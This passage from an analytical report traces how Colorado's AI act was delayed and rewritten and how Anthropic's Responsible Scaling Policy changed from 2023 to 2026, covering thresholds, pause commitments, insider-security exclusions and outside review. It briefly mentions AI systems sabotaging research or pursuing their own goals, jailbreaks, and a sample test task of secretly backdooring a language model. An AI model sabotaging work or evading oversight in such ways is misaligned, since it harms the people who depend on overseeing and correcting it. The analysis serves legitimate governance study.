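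Businesses have also asked for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the final rules would arrive only shortly before companies had to follow them. He asked Weiser's office to give companies at least twelve months after publishing the rules, or a grace period, though he acknowledged that it might lack the power to extend the date. The office instead said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. As with the phased enforcement of REAL ID, the official date would hold but many companies would feel little pressure to meet it. At the October hearing on the draft rules, EPIC pressed for stronger ones.

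### Whether the delay caused the rewrite

The act's substance had been in dispute for more than a year when lawmakers agreed to the delay. The three officials who mattered most had promised changes in June 2024, and a bill to redefine "algorithmic discrimination" had already failed. Lawmakers settled for the delay after another attempt to rewrite the act failed, so the delay did not create the demand for a weaker law.

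The postponement probably affected which rewrite passed. In August 2025 technology companies could refuse the liability deal because postponement was available. Without that option, they would have had to choose between the deal and an act that started in five months. They might still have refused and relied on the courts or on changes in early 2026, but at greater risk. Nine months later they got a law without the liability rule they had opposed.

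The delay also made repeal easier. Without the delay, the act would have been in force for 102 days when Polis signed the replacement. By then, some people would have received explanations and appeals, and some companies would have paid for their first assessments. Instead, as with the swap-dealer threshold, lawmakers could drop the stricter rule before anyone had relied on it or seen how it worked in practice.

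Supporters of Colorado's delay said they wanted time to renegotiate the act, whereas the EU postponed its rules mainly so that standards and regulators could catch up. A delay sought for renegotiation seems much more likely to end in a changed text.

It is too early to know how long the new text will last, but the lopsided votes make a return to the 2024 duties seem unlikely soon. Rodriguez and Titone, the old act's most obvious champions, both backed the replacement, and term limits end Rodriguez's time in the Senate after 2026.

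## Anthropic's safety levels and testing schedule, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, needs only its own board's approval to change its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the frontier safety frameworks, whereas Colorado needed two legislative chambers and a governor to weaken its AI law. Anthropic amended the policy three times between September 2023 and May 2025, changing a testing schedule and several definitions, and kept a changelog. Readers can therefore compare the two kinds of change within one document, with the same people in charge throughout.

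Anthropic (2023) published the first version on 19 September 2023 and based its structure on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), such as Claude 2, showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Before training such a model further, Anthropic had to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from criminals and most other non-state thieves. Before releasing it, the company had to show that experts could not get it to help with a catastrophe.

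### Three days late, then three months longer

In 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and "every 3 months". Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to build an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. The three-month rule was meant to catch gains that need little new computing power, such as those from better tools or fine-tuning.

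In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It said the extra time had produced better tests and that the lapse posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and improving their methods.

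That reason is plausible because rushed testers can miss a dangerous ability, and Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. Anthropic also kept the fourfold trigger, so a much more capable model would still need testing before six months had passed.

The new wording was looser than a firm six-month limit. Anthropic would check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and would "ideally" finish full testing within about a month after that. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety policies, objected to "routinely" and wanted a firm promise of a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee replied that the text already committed the company to this. Stein-Perlman disagreed, because the company could check after five and a half months, find no test due,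 and not check again until seven and a half. He accepted that Anthropic surely intended a six-month limit, and thought six months was fine for now. He was more worried about such gaps once models came close to being dangerous.

Anthropic has not restored the three-month interval. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept it at six months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits Anthropic to a report on its models' risks every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic missed the deadline by only three days, but by July 2026 the longer interval that followed had been in place for almost 21 months. Unlike the delay from a postponed start date, a longer interval stays in place until someone shortens it.

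The late test was one of four lapses that Anthropic reported in October 2024. Anthropic responded to three of them by changing the policy. It had replaced the sample autonomy tests without updating the document, so the new version no longer specified the tests. It had also failed to show in one area that its tests left the promised sixfold safety margin, so it dropped the number. Rewriting rules after breaking them looks bad, but Anthropic said nobody knew how to measure that margin with any confidence.

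### What "ASL" refers to

In 2023, "ASL-3" could mean either a kind of model or the protections that model needed. Anthropic defined "an ASL-3 model as one that can" do certain dangerous things. In the October 2024 version of its policy, an ASL standard is only "a set of technical and operational measures", and separate capability thresholds determine which measures a model needs.

This was the most literal redefinition of the four, but it probably removed the least protection by itself. According to a footnote in the first version, the term already referred primarily to safety measures. The change mainly allowed Anthropic to require some of a level's protections without the rest. Previously, a model that crossed either ASL-3 threshold needed the full set of protections against theft and misuse. After the change, a model that could do a junior researcher's job needed ASL-3 protection against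 theft, but not automatically against misuse.

### The autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint

The first version treated a model as ASL-3 if it achieved a "50% aggregate success rate" on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. The five sample tasks included writing a simple worm that spreads across badly secured computers and secretly altering an open-source language model to insult anyone who asks about its birthday.

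If a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to pause training unless its ASL-3 security was ready. The company could have decided that the test was too cautious, but it would then have had to write new tests and get the board to approve a revised policy before resuming training.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks, the company would do more testing and publish an update. It would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reached the checkpoint, but reaching it did not oblige the company to pause. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed these abilities required ASL-3.

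The old test was crude because it had only five tasks. A model able to do 60% of all such tasks would pass fewer than three of the five, and so miss the threshold, about 32% of the time. That is a reason to use more tasks, but it doesn't show that the abilities are safe. The changelog gives Anthropic's conclusion about their safety but not the evidence behind it.

The change matters most for a model that is good at long software tasks but poor at biology. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, because of concerns about weapons, so the old autonomy threshold would have added little for that model.

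The autonomy threshold also caused a dispute over whether Anthropic had reinterpreted it before amending it. Stein-Perlman accused the company of treating the ASL-3 threshold as only a warning level in its report on Claude 3 Opus, but withdrew the accusation after an Anthropic employee disagreed and another reader worked through the wording. The policy and the report were both public, but Stein-Perlman, who follows these policies closely, had misread them.

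### The promise to define ASL-4

The 2023 policy included a promise meant to keep the rules ahead of the models: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". The October 2024 version kept a looser commitment, under which Anthropic would add ASL-4 thresholds to the policy and, before deploying any model that crossed an ASL-3 threshold, test it against the ASL-4 thresholds.

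On 31 March 2025 Anthropic dropped its original promise to define each level in advance. According to the changelog reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), defining levels in advance would add "unnecessary complexity" because dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a stricter set of protections. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 fifty-two days after the change.

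Garrison Lovely reported the missing definition on the day of the release, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 redefinition of "ASL". The changelog, however, dates the end of the promise to March 2025. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered the tests that would warn of those capabilities.

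Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) contained two thresholds that required ASL-4 protections, one for models that substantially help a state's weapons programme and one for models that dramatically speed up AI progress. (The threshold numbers don't match the safety levels, since "AI R&D-4" required ASL-3 security and "AI R&D-5" required ASL-4.) But the policy did not set out the tests, and Anthropic left the details of ASL-4 protections for the weapons threshold to "a future update".

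Under the 2023 text, Anthropic would have had to settle its ASL-4 tests before training beyond the point where a model triggered ASL-3. It assessed Opus 4 and announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, so it had some way of testing by release. The old promise mattered mainly because setting the tests first would have kept the company from adjusting them after seeing how its new model performed.

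Lovely also asked what a commitment is worth if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, saying that changes require board approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that advises on them. That process may well prevent careless changes, but it did not give the public a chance to object before this one took effect.

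### Which insiders count

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to guard against "most insider risk" at ASL-3. The promise excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the promise to "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

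Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. Suppose a criminal gang bribes an engineer who can request a few hours on such a system. Under the old text, Anthropic would have had to guard against the engineer, because no state was involved. Under the new text, it would not, though it would still have to guard against a recruiter with no access to those systems. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop, and the exclusion of sophisticated insiders appears only in a footnote.

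If Anthropic could not meet the older standard when a model needed it, the policy required temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were impossible too, the company would have had to delete the model's weights.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected the day after ASL-3 took effect. Anthropic had not said how many employees had such access, and he thought it could be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that the company could keep out organised cybercrime groups, as it still promised, without protecting against misuse of that access, because criminals often break in by hijacking an employee's account.

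Anthropic had given its reasons in the changelog, which version 3.4 reproduces. It argued that the danger at the first weapons threshold comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) is more likely than theft to lead to this. It also thought too few employees were capable of theft to affect the risk much. For models that automate research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

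Greenblatt replied that a stolen model could spread widely, and that a hostile or careless developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. The first objection seems weaker, and Greenblatt had some sympathy for Anthropic's position on weapons. The second is stronger, because in October 2024 Anthropic itself had expected models at its research threshold to need protection even against theft by states. But Opus 4 triggered ASL-3 because of weapons, so the second objection mattered less at the time.

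The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic changed the rule to avoid breaching it. If the company had decided before 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, the stricter standard would have applied then, and Anthropic may not have met it, though Greenblatt acknowledged that it could have complied through temporary measures. The changelog explains why Anthropic thought the exclusion acceptable but not why it made the change that week, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company was avoiding a breach or correcting an excessive rule. Greenblatt did not think the lower security mattered much for Opus 4 itself, and he considered other companies' commitments worse.

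### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic has a web page for updates to the policy as well as the changelog inside it. Readers who relied on the web page would have missed several changes:

| Change | Updates page | Changelog |
|---|---|---|
| Testing interval extended to six months | Explained, along with the missed deadline | Explained |
| New meaning of "ASL" | Not mentioned | Explained |
| Autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint | Not mentioned | Explained |
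| Promise to define the next level dropped | Only the replacement promise mentioned | Explained |
| More insiders excluded | Described as a "minor revision" | Explained |
| Safeguards can fall if a rival lacks them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Anthropic had discussed the dropped promise in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the updates page. Lovely's original article did not mention this, but he later added it. "Quietly" is therefore a fair description of how Anthropic publicised the change, but the company did not hide it.

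The last change in the table is harder to excuse. In 2023 Anthropic said it might substantially loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. It added that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. In October 2024 it replaced the emergency clause with a footnote. Under the footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and put the world at serious risk. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

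Stein-Perlman compared the two passages. He thought the idea behind the footnote was fine, but wanted Anthropic to promise a much blunter public warning if it ever used the footnote. The October 2024 changelog lists only the changes Anthropic considered "most notable", and omits this one. Stein-Perlman also noticed that Anthropic had never published the detailed list of ASL-2 security measures it had promised after a report by the research organisation RAND.

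### What became stricter

The October 2024 version also strengthened the policy, probably most by changing the burden of proof. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was safely below each threshold, or treat it as having crossed that threshold. This clause soon affected Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but applied them because it could not clearly rule out the need, Obsolete reported.

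Anthropic also added the threshold for AI that automates research, and promised an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Staff could report breaches anonymously, and the company would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. It now measured weapons risk against what people could do with online resources from 2023, a fixed baseline like OpenAI's. Version 2.1 added the threshold for help to state weapons programmes and described the safety case that a model at the first research threshold would need. The changelog for version 2.2 lists only the insider exclusion.

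A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post relayed a claim from someone at SaferAI that the October 2024 version was weaker and vaguer than the first. Stein-Perlman agreed that it was vaguer and that some parts were weaker, including the trigger for AI research. But another reader pointed out that the new security standard was much more specific about which attackers it covered. Stein-Perlman came to think that a company would waste effort by committing to exact security measures years ahead. Because the new standard listed specific attackers, Anthropic had to edit the text when it later wanted to exclude more insiders, and anyone could compare the new wording with the old. The 2023 text referred more loosely to "non-state attackers", which the company might have reinterpreted without editing it.

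### How long the changes lasted

Anthropic had not restored any of the old rules by July 2026, although its board could have done so at any time. Version 3.0 replaced the whole policy in February 2026, nine months after the insider exclusion and sixteen months after the October 2024 changes. The current text no longer lists the controls required at each future safety level. It recommends protection against even the most privileged insiders, but only for the industry as a whole at the most advanced threshold, and Anthropic does not promise to follow that recommendation alone.

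The longer testing interval has therefore lasted about as well as the changed definitions. This fits the earlier prediction that the gap would be small in company frameworks, but only because Anthropic reversed neither kind of change.

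## Anthropic's pause commitment and its threshold for automated research

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to stop if the company's safeguards fell behind its models, a promise that had been central to every earlier version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next safety level. In version 2.2, Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

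Anthropic dropped this pause commitment openly and all at once in 2026. By contrast, it reworded the policy's threshold for automated AI research three times between February and July of that year, redefining what triggers a duty under the policy.

### What replaced the promise to pause

For each danger, the new policy lists the protections Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do, and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt to keep the risk low. Anthropic says about the industry-wide protections that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

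Anthropic's own list and the industry list are similar on the most immediate danger. Once a model can help someone with a basic science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 ones it has used since May 2025. The lists differ much more on AI that automates research. The industry list includes security that would stop even leading states from stealing a model, and internal controls that the company's own chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, assessments of how its models behave, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. It could keep these promises even if a foreign intelligence service stole a model.

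Two new kinds of document support the plans. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not regard as hard commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company must explain how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Anthropic now has to explain why it is going ahead, instead of having to stop if it cannot keep the risk acceptable.

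In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, determining whether a model had crossed a threshold had proved much harder than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, for example, but a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest protections alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes RAND's highest level of model security as "currently not possible".

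Anthropic also said it had rejected the option of defining the later safety levels so that they were easy to meet, because it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. That would have been the quiet conversion that Mahoney and Thelen's grid predicts for company frameworks. Anthropic instead rewrote the document openly, as Hacker's version predicts. Outsiders could at least see what they had lost, although in the changelog Anthropic only describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement.

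### From an emergency exception to the normal rule

Anthropic had been widening its exceptions for competitors since 2024, as the previous section described. Version 3.0 took this much further.

| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards fall short | How rivals can change this |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | It must pause | Only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state's reckless AI project |
| 2024 | It must pause | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones and puts the world at serious risk |
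| 2026 | It has no general duty to pause | A duty to delay arises only if rivals are clearly behind or all demonstrably careful |

The 2026 duties to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, Anthropic must match their overall level of protection and delay until it does. It has also promised a "significant effort" to copy any better protection that a rival uses at a similar cost, but not necessarily to delay for it.

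Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all close to automating research, and one of the rivals is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it has no lead and its rivals are not all careful. The same would be true if that rival were instead so secretive that Anthropic lacked strong evidence about its safeguards. Under the 2024 footnote, a careless rival gave Anthropic a reason to invoke an exception, which it no longer needs.

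The rewrite did add a check on this reasoning. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals would create the same risk anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the safety officer. The company must also publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. Anthropic only has to consult the Trust about changes to the policy, so the Trust has more power over this kind of decision than over the policy itself.

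### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

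The best defence is that the pause commitment was never unconditional. Anthropic's board could always revise the policy. The company also warned in the 2024 footnote that it might loosen its rules in response to a rival's conduct, though it had rejected that excuse in the 2023 text.

In the new policy, Anthropic worries that careful developers will pause while careless ones set the pace, but acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic dropped the commitment in advance, in case the situation arose, instead of using the exception it had reserved. The charge that it broke a promise therefore seems mostly fair, even though it followed its own procedure for changing the policy.

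It is less clear how much protection the old promise would have given. Anthropic had never fully specified the protections its more advanced models would need, and if one company really cannot provide the strictest of them, keeping the promise would eventually have meant stopping for a long time. A promise to pause until protections are ready matters most when they are hard to provide. Anthropic took that difficulty to show that the promise was unrealistic, but a company that drops the promise for this reason was only ever committed to keeping it when the protections were easy to provide.

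### Five wordings of the research threshold

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in one step but changed the threshold for automated research gradually. It first set the threshold in October 2024, at the point where a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or could cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

| Version | Threshold | What crossing it required | How long the wording lasted |
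|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI can do a junior researcher's job, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Security against theft even by states | Five and a half months |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March 2025) | Two separate thresholds, one for the junior researcher's job and one for dramatic acceleration | Junior researcher: ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case" on misalignment. Acceleration: ASL-4 security | Eleven months |
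| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | No unilateral pause; plans, public goals and reports | Five weeks |
| 3.1 to 3.3 (April 2026) | AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI | The company plan, outside review of heavily redacted reports, and the duties that depend on rivals | Fourteen weeks |
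| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much | As in 3.1 | Five months so far |

The biggest change in the table is from one junior researcher to the entire research staff. A model that could do every junior job at Anthropic would have crossed the threshold in 2025, but under the current text it would not, unless it also doubled the pace of progress. (Anthropic does count AI that replaces the staff at up to five times their cost, so the replacement would not have to be cheap.)

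Crossing the old threshold for junior work also required Anthropic to make the affirmative case, which meant identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had mitigated them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so relied on more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold.

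Although the timing looks suspicious, Anthropic must now cover misalignment in its Risk Reports every few months, whether or not a model has crossed any research threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the subject. The analysis has become routine and arguably better, but Anthropic is no longer obliged to reach a satisfactory answer. It says it expects to keep meeting the industry standard on sabotage but cannot guarantee it.

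Anthropic also reversed the burden of proof it set itself in October 2024. Under version 3.1 and later versions, the research threshold is met "if we determine" that it is. Uncertain cases used to lead to more protection, but now they do so only if Anthropic decides they should.

### Why a steady pace does not count

A numerical example illustrates the difference between versions 3.1 and 3.4. Anthropic supposes that in one year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make AI development 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, AI development would become 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective, rather than 2 × 9 = 18 times.

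More generally, if a year's progress would be a factor of *b* without AI and is actually a factor of *g*, the speed-up is log *g* / log *b*. The threshold requires a speed-up of at least 2.

This threshold is much harder to reach than a doubling of researchers' output. Suppose AI doubles the rate at which algorithms improve, so that their efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, while computing power still triples. Progress is then 3 × 9 = 27-fold a year, which is a speed-up of 1.5. To reach the 81-fold progress that a doubling requires with the same computing power, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before. Some readers had taken version 3.0 to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in version 3.1 and described the change as a clarification.

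Now suppose that progress was ninefold a year, but computing power stops growing. Without AI, progress would fall to threefold a year. But AI doubles the rate at which algorithms improve, so progress stays at ninefold.

Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared actual progress only with what it would expect without AI. In this case, it would expect a 3-fold gain a year without AI, and the actual gain is 9-fold. That counts as double the rate because two successive 3-fold gains make a 9-fold gain. Under version 3.4, progress must also be double the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. That pace was 9-fold a year, so doubling it would take an 81-fold gain a year, far above the actual 9-fold.

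Anthropic explained in the changelog that a constant pace is good reason to expect that pace to continue, because whatever is slowing progress may keep offsetting what AI adds. The threshold is meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster rate, and a steady pace of 9 does not fit that description.

This argument is sensible as far as speed is concerned, but in the example AI would account for half of Anthropic's pace, and staff might struggle to check that much AI work even if the overall pace never changed. Several of the protections attached to the threshold, such as logging all critical development and searching the logs for signs of sabotage, are at least as useful against that problem as against rapid acceleration.

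The new wording also excludes more than the explanation covers:

| Pace without AI | Actual pace | Speed-up from AI | Compared with past best of 9 | Version 3.1 pace test | Version 3.4 pace test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| 5 | 25 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Met | Not met |
| 9 | 27 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Not met | Not met |
| 9 | 81 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Met | Met |

When the pace without AI is 5 and the actual pace is 25, progress is about one and a half times as fast as it has ever been, though it would have slowed down without AI. Anthropic's argument about a steady trend doesn't explain why this case should fall short of the threshold.

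Both versions also require it to be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling. Under version 3.1 it was enough that the trend "could" lead to more acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this "seems likely". But version 3.4 also partly restores an older idea, since version 3.0 had measured progress against a historical pace too. The broader test in version 3.1 lasted 97 days, one of the shortest periods for any definition in the cases so far.

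In May 2026, version 3.3 made the threshold for help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. The weapons previously had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and now comparable damage is enough. But the AI used to have to help an expert team "significantly", and now it must replace a world-class specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that could give useful advice on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but couldn't replace a specialist, might have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one. If a model could fully replace a specialist, but only on a weapon about as bad as COVID-19, it would cross just the new threshold.

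### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic had to apply the new research threshold almost immediately, because its August 2026 Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend since.

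This closely resembles the steady-pace example. If progress sped up in 2025 for other reasons, and AI then kept it from slowing down, the 2025 pace could count under version 3.4 as part of the baseline that AI has to double. The revision may therefore have mattered in Anthropic's actual situation, not just in a hypothetical one. But Anthropic estimated that even the speed-up from AI was less than twofold, so its July models might not have met the threshold under the earlier wording either.

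The private version of the report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 "seems plausible".

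METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean progress of about 76 times a year instead of 81. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but METR thought "roughly 2" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

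METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's research was too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In the policy's example, that range corresponds to annual increases of about 17-fold to 729-fold. Nobody can measure progress well enough to tell whether the acceleration is above or below 2, so the outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof. The October 2024 rule would have treated a model that had plausibly crossed a threshold as having crossed it, whereas METR's finding had no automatic consequence under version 3.4.

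METR's reviews have still had some influence. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the first Risk Report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed. By August, acceleration short of full automation was central to the argument.

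### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold appeared in an unusual place, the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. Zinner traces the wording through three drafts. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and by then it was also warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on what current models had shown.

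The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in an accompanying report that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy applies should Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can face serious legal trouble for misleading investors, which might explain why the news first appeared in the prospectus.

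This counts against the idea that Anthropic was simply eroding its threshold. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done, so a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have waited for clearer results. Anthropic made the decision early, under a text it had tightened four months before. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR lists predictions for future models among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing, and the prospectus doesn't say how much acceleration the company expects, or when.

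The episode also suggests that narrowing a capability threshold can work much like a delay. If Anthropic had already met the version 3.1 wording on 8 July, the stricter wording postponed the decision by 125 days, until AI progress brought the company past the new threshold. The faster AI improves, the less a given narrowing of a capability threshold matters. Narrowing a legal definition such as "safety component" doesn't work like a delay, because a packaging machine that falls outside the definition won't come to meet it as AI improves.

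The pause commitment is different because Anthropic removed what was supposed to happen after a model crossed the threshold, and no amount of progress will restore it.

### What crossing the threshold required

If Anthropic had decided under version 2.2 that one of its models could dramatically accelerate AI progress, it would have had to hold the model back until ASL-4 security was in place. Under version 3.4 the consequences are milder, and some of them do not clearly apply when the threshold is met by a forecast.

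| Duty in version 3.4 | Does the November decision trigger it? |
|---|---|
| Carry out the company plan for automated research | Yes, but Anthropic had already completed parts of it |
| Have an outside expert review any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model | Probably not until Anthropic decides that a particular model has crossed |
| Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater research risks | Not by itself, since the decision rests on future models |
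| Delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead | Possibly, because the clause covers models it "will imminently develop", but it would need clear evidence that no rival is close |
| Delay until it matches its competitors' protections | Only with strong evidence that all relevant competitors are careful |

Anthropic had started its ambitious security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company finished another item, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards that was supposed to match or beat everyone in its public bug-bounty programme. Its deadline was January 2027. Finishing early is to Anthropic's credit and supports its claim that achievable goals can push staff to work faster. But Anthropic was confident enough to promise these protections in advance, while the security it thinks the industry needs at this threshold is still only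 a recommendation.

The rules on outside review have become somewhat stronger. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, but METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway. In July Anthropic also added a requirement to disclose every redaction in general terms. At the same time, it stopped giving the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance and now guarantees it to only 200 employees, so fewer people could notice if the public version were misleading.

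Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, and version 3.4 was still current. The company had told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further. Its next Risk Report is due by February 2027.

### A delay that no clause required

On 30 November, three weeks after the prospectus, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was slowing down anyway. It had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay,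 and smaller-scale research continued.

Version 3.4 required none of these steps, which Amodei called voluntary and unilateral. In April the company had added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and it used that freedom seven months later.

At least some observers had not expected the decision. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published a month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) read the first draft of the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would invite outside evaluators into the company but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. In the same draft, Anthropic described using AI to build better AI as the core of its business and warned that it would fall behind its rivals without it. A company that tells investors this and then postpones its next model is accepting a real disadvantage, though not necessarily a large one.

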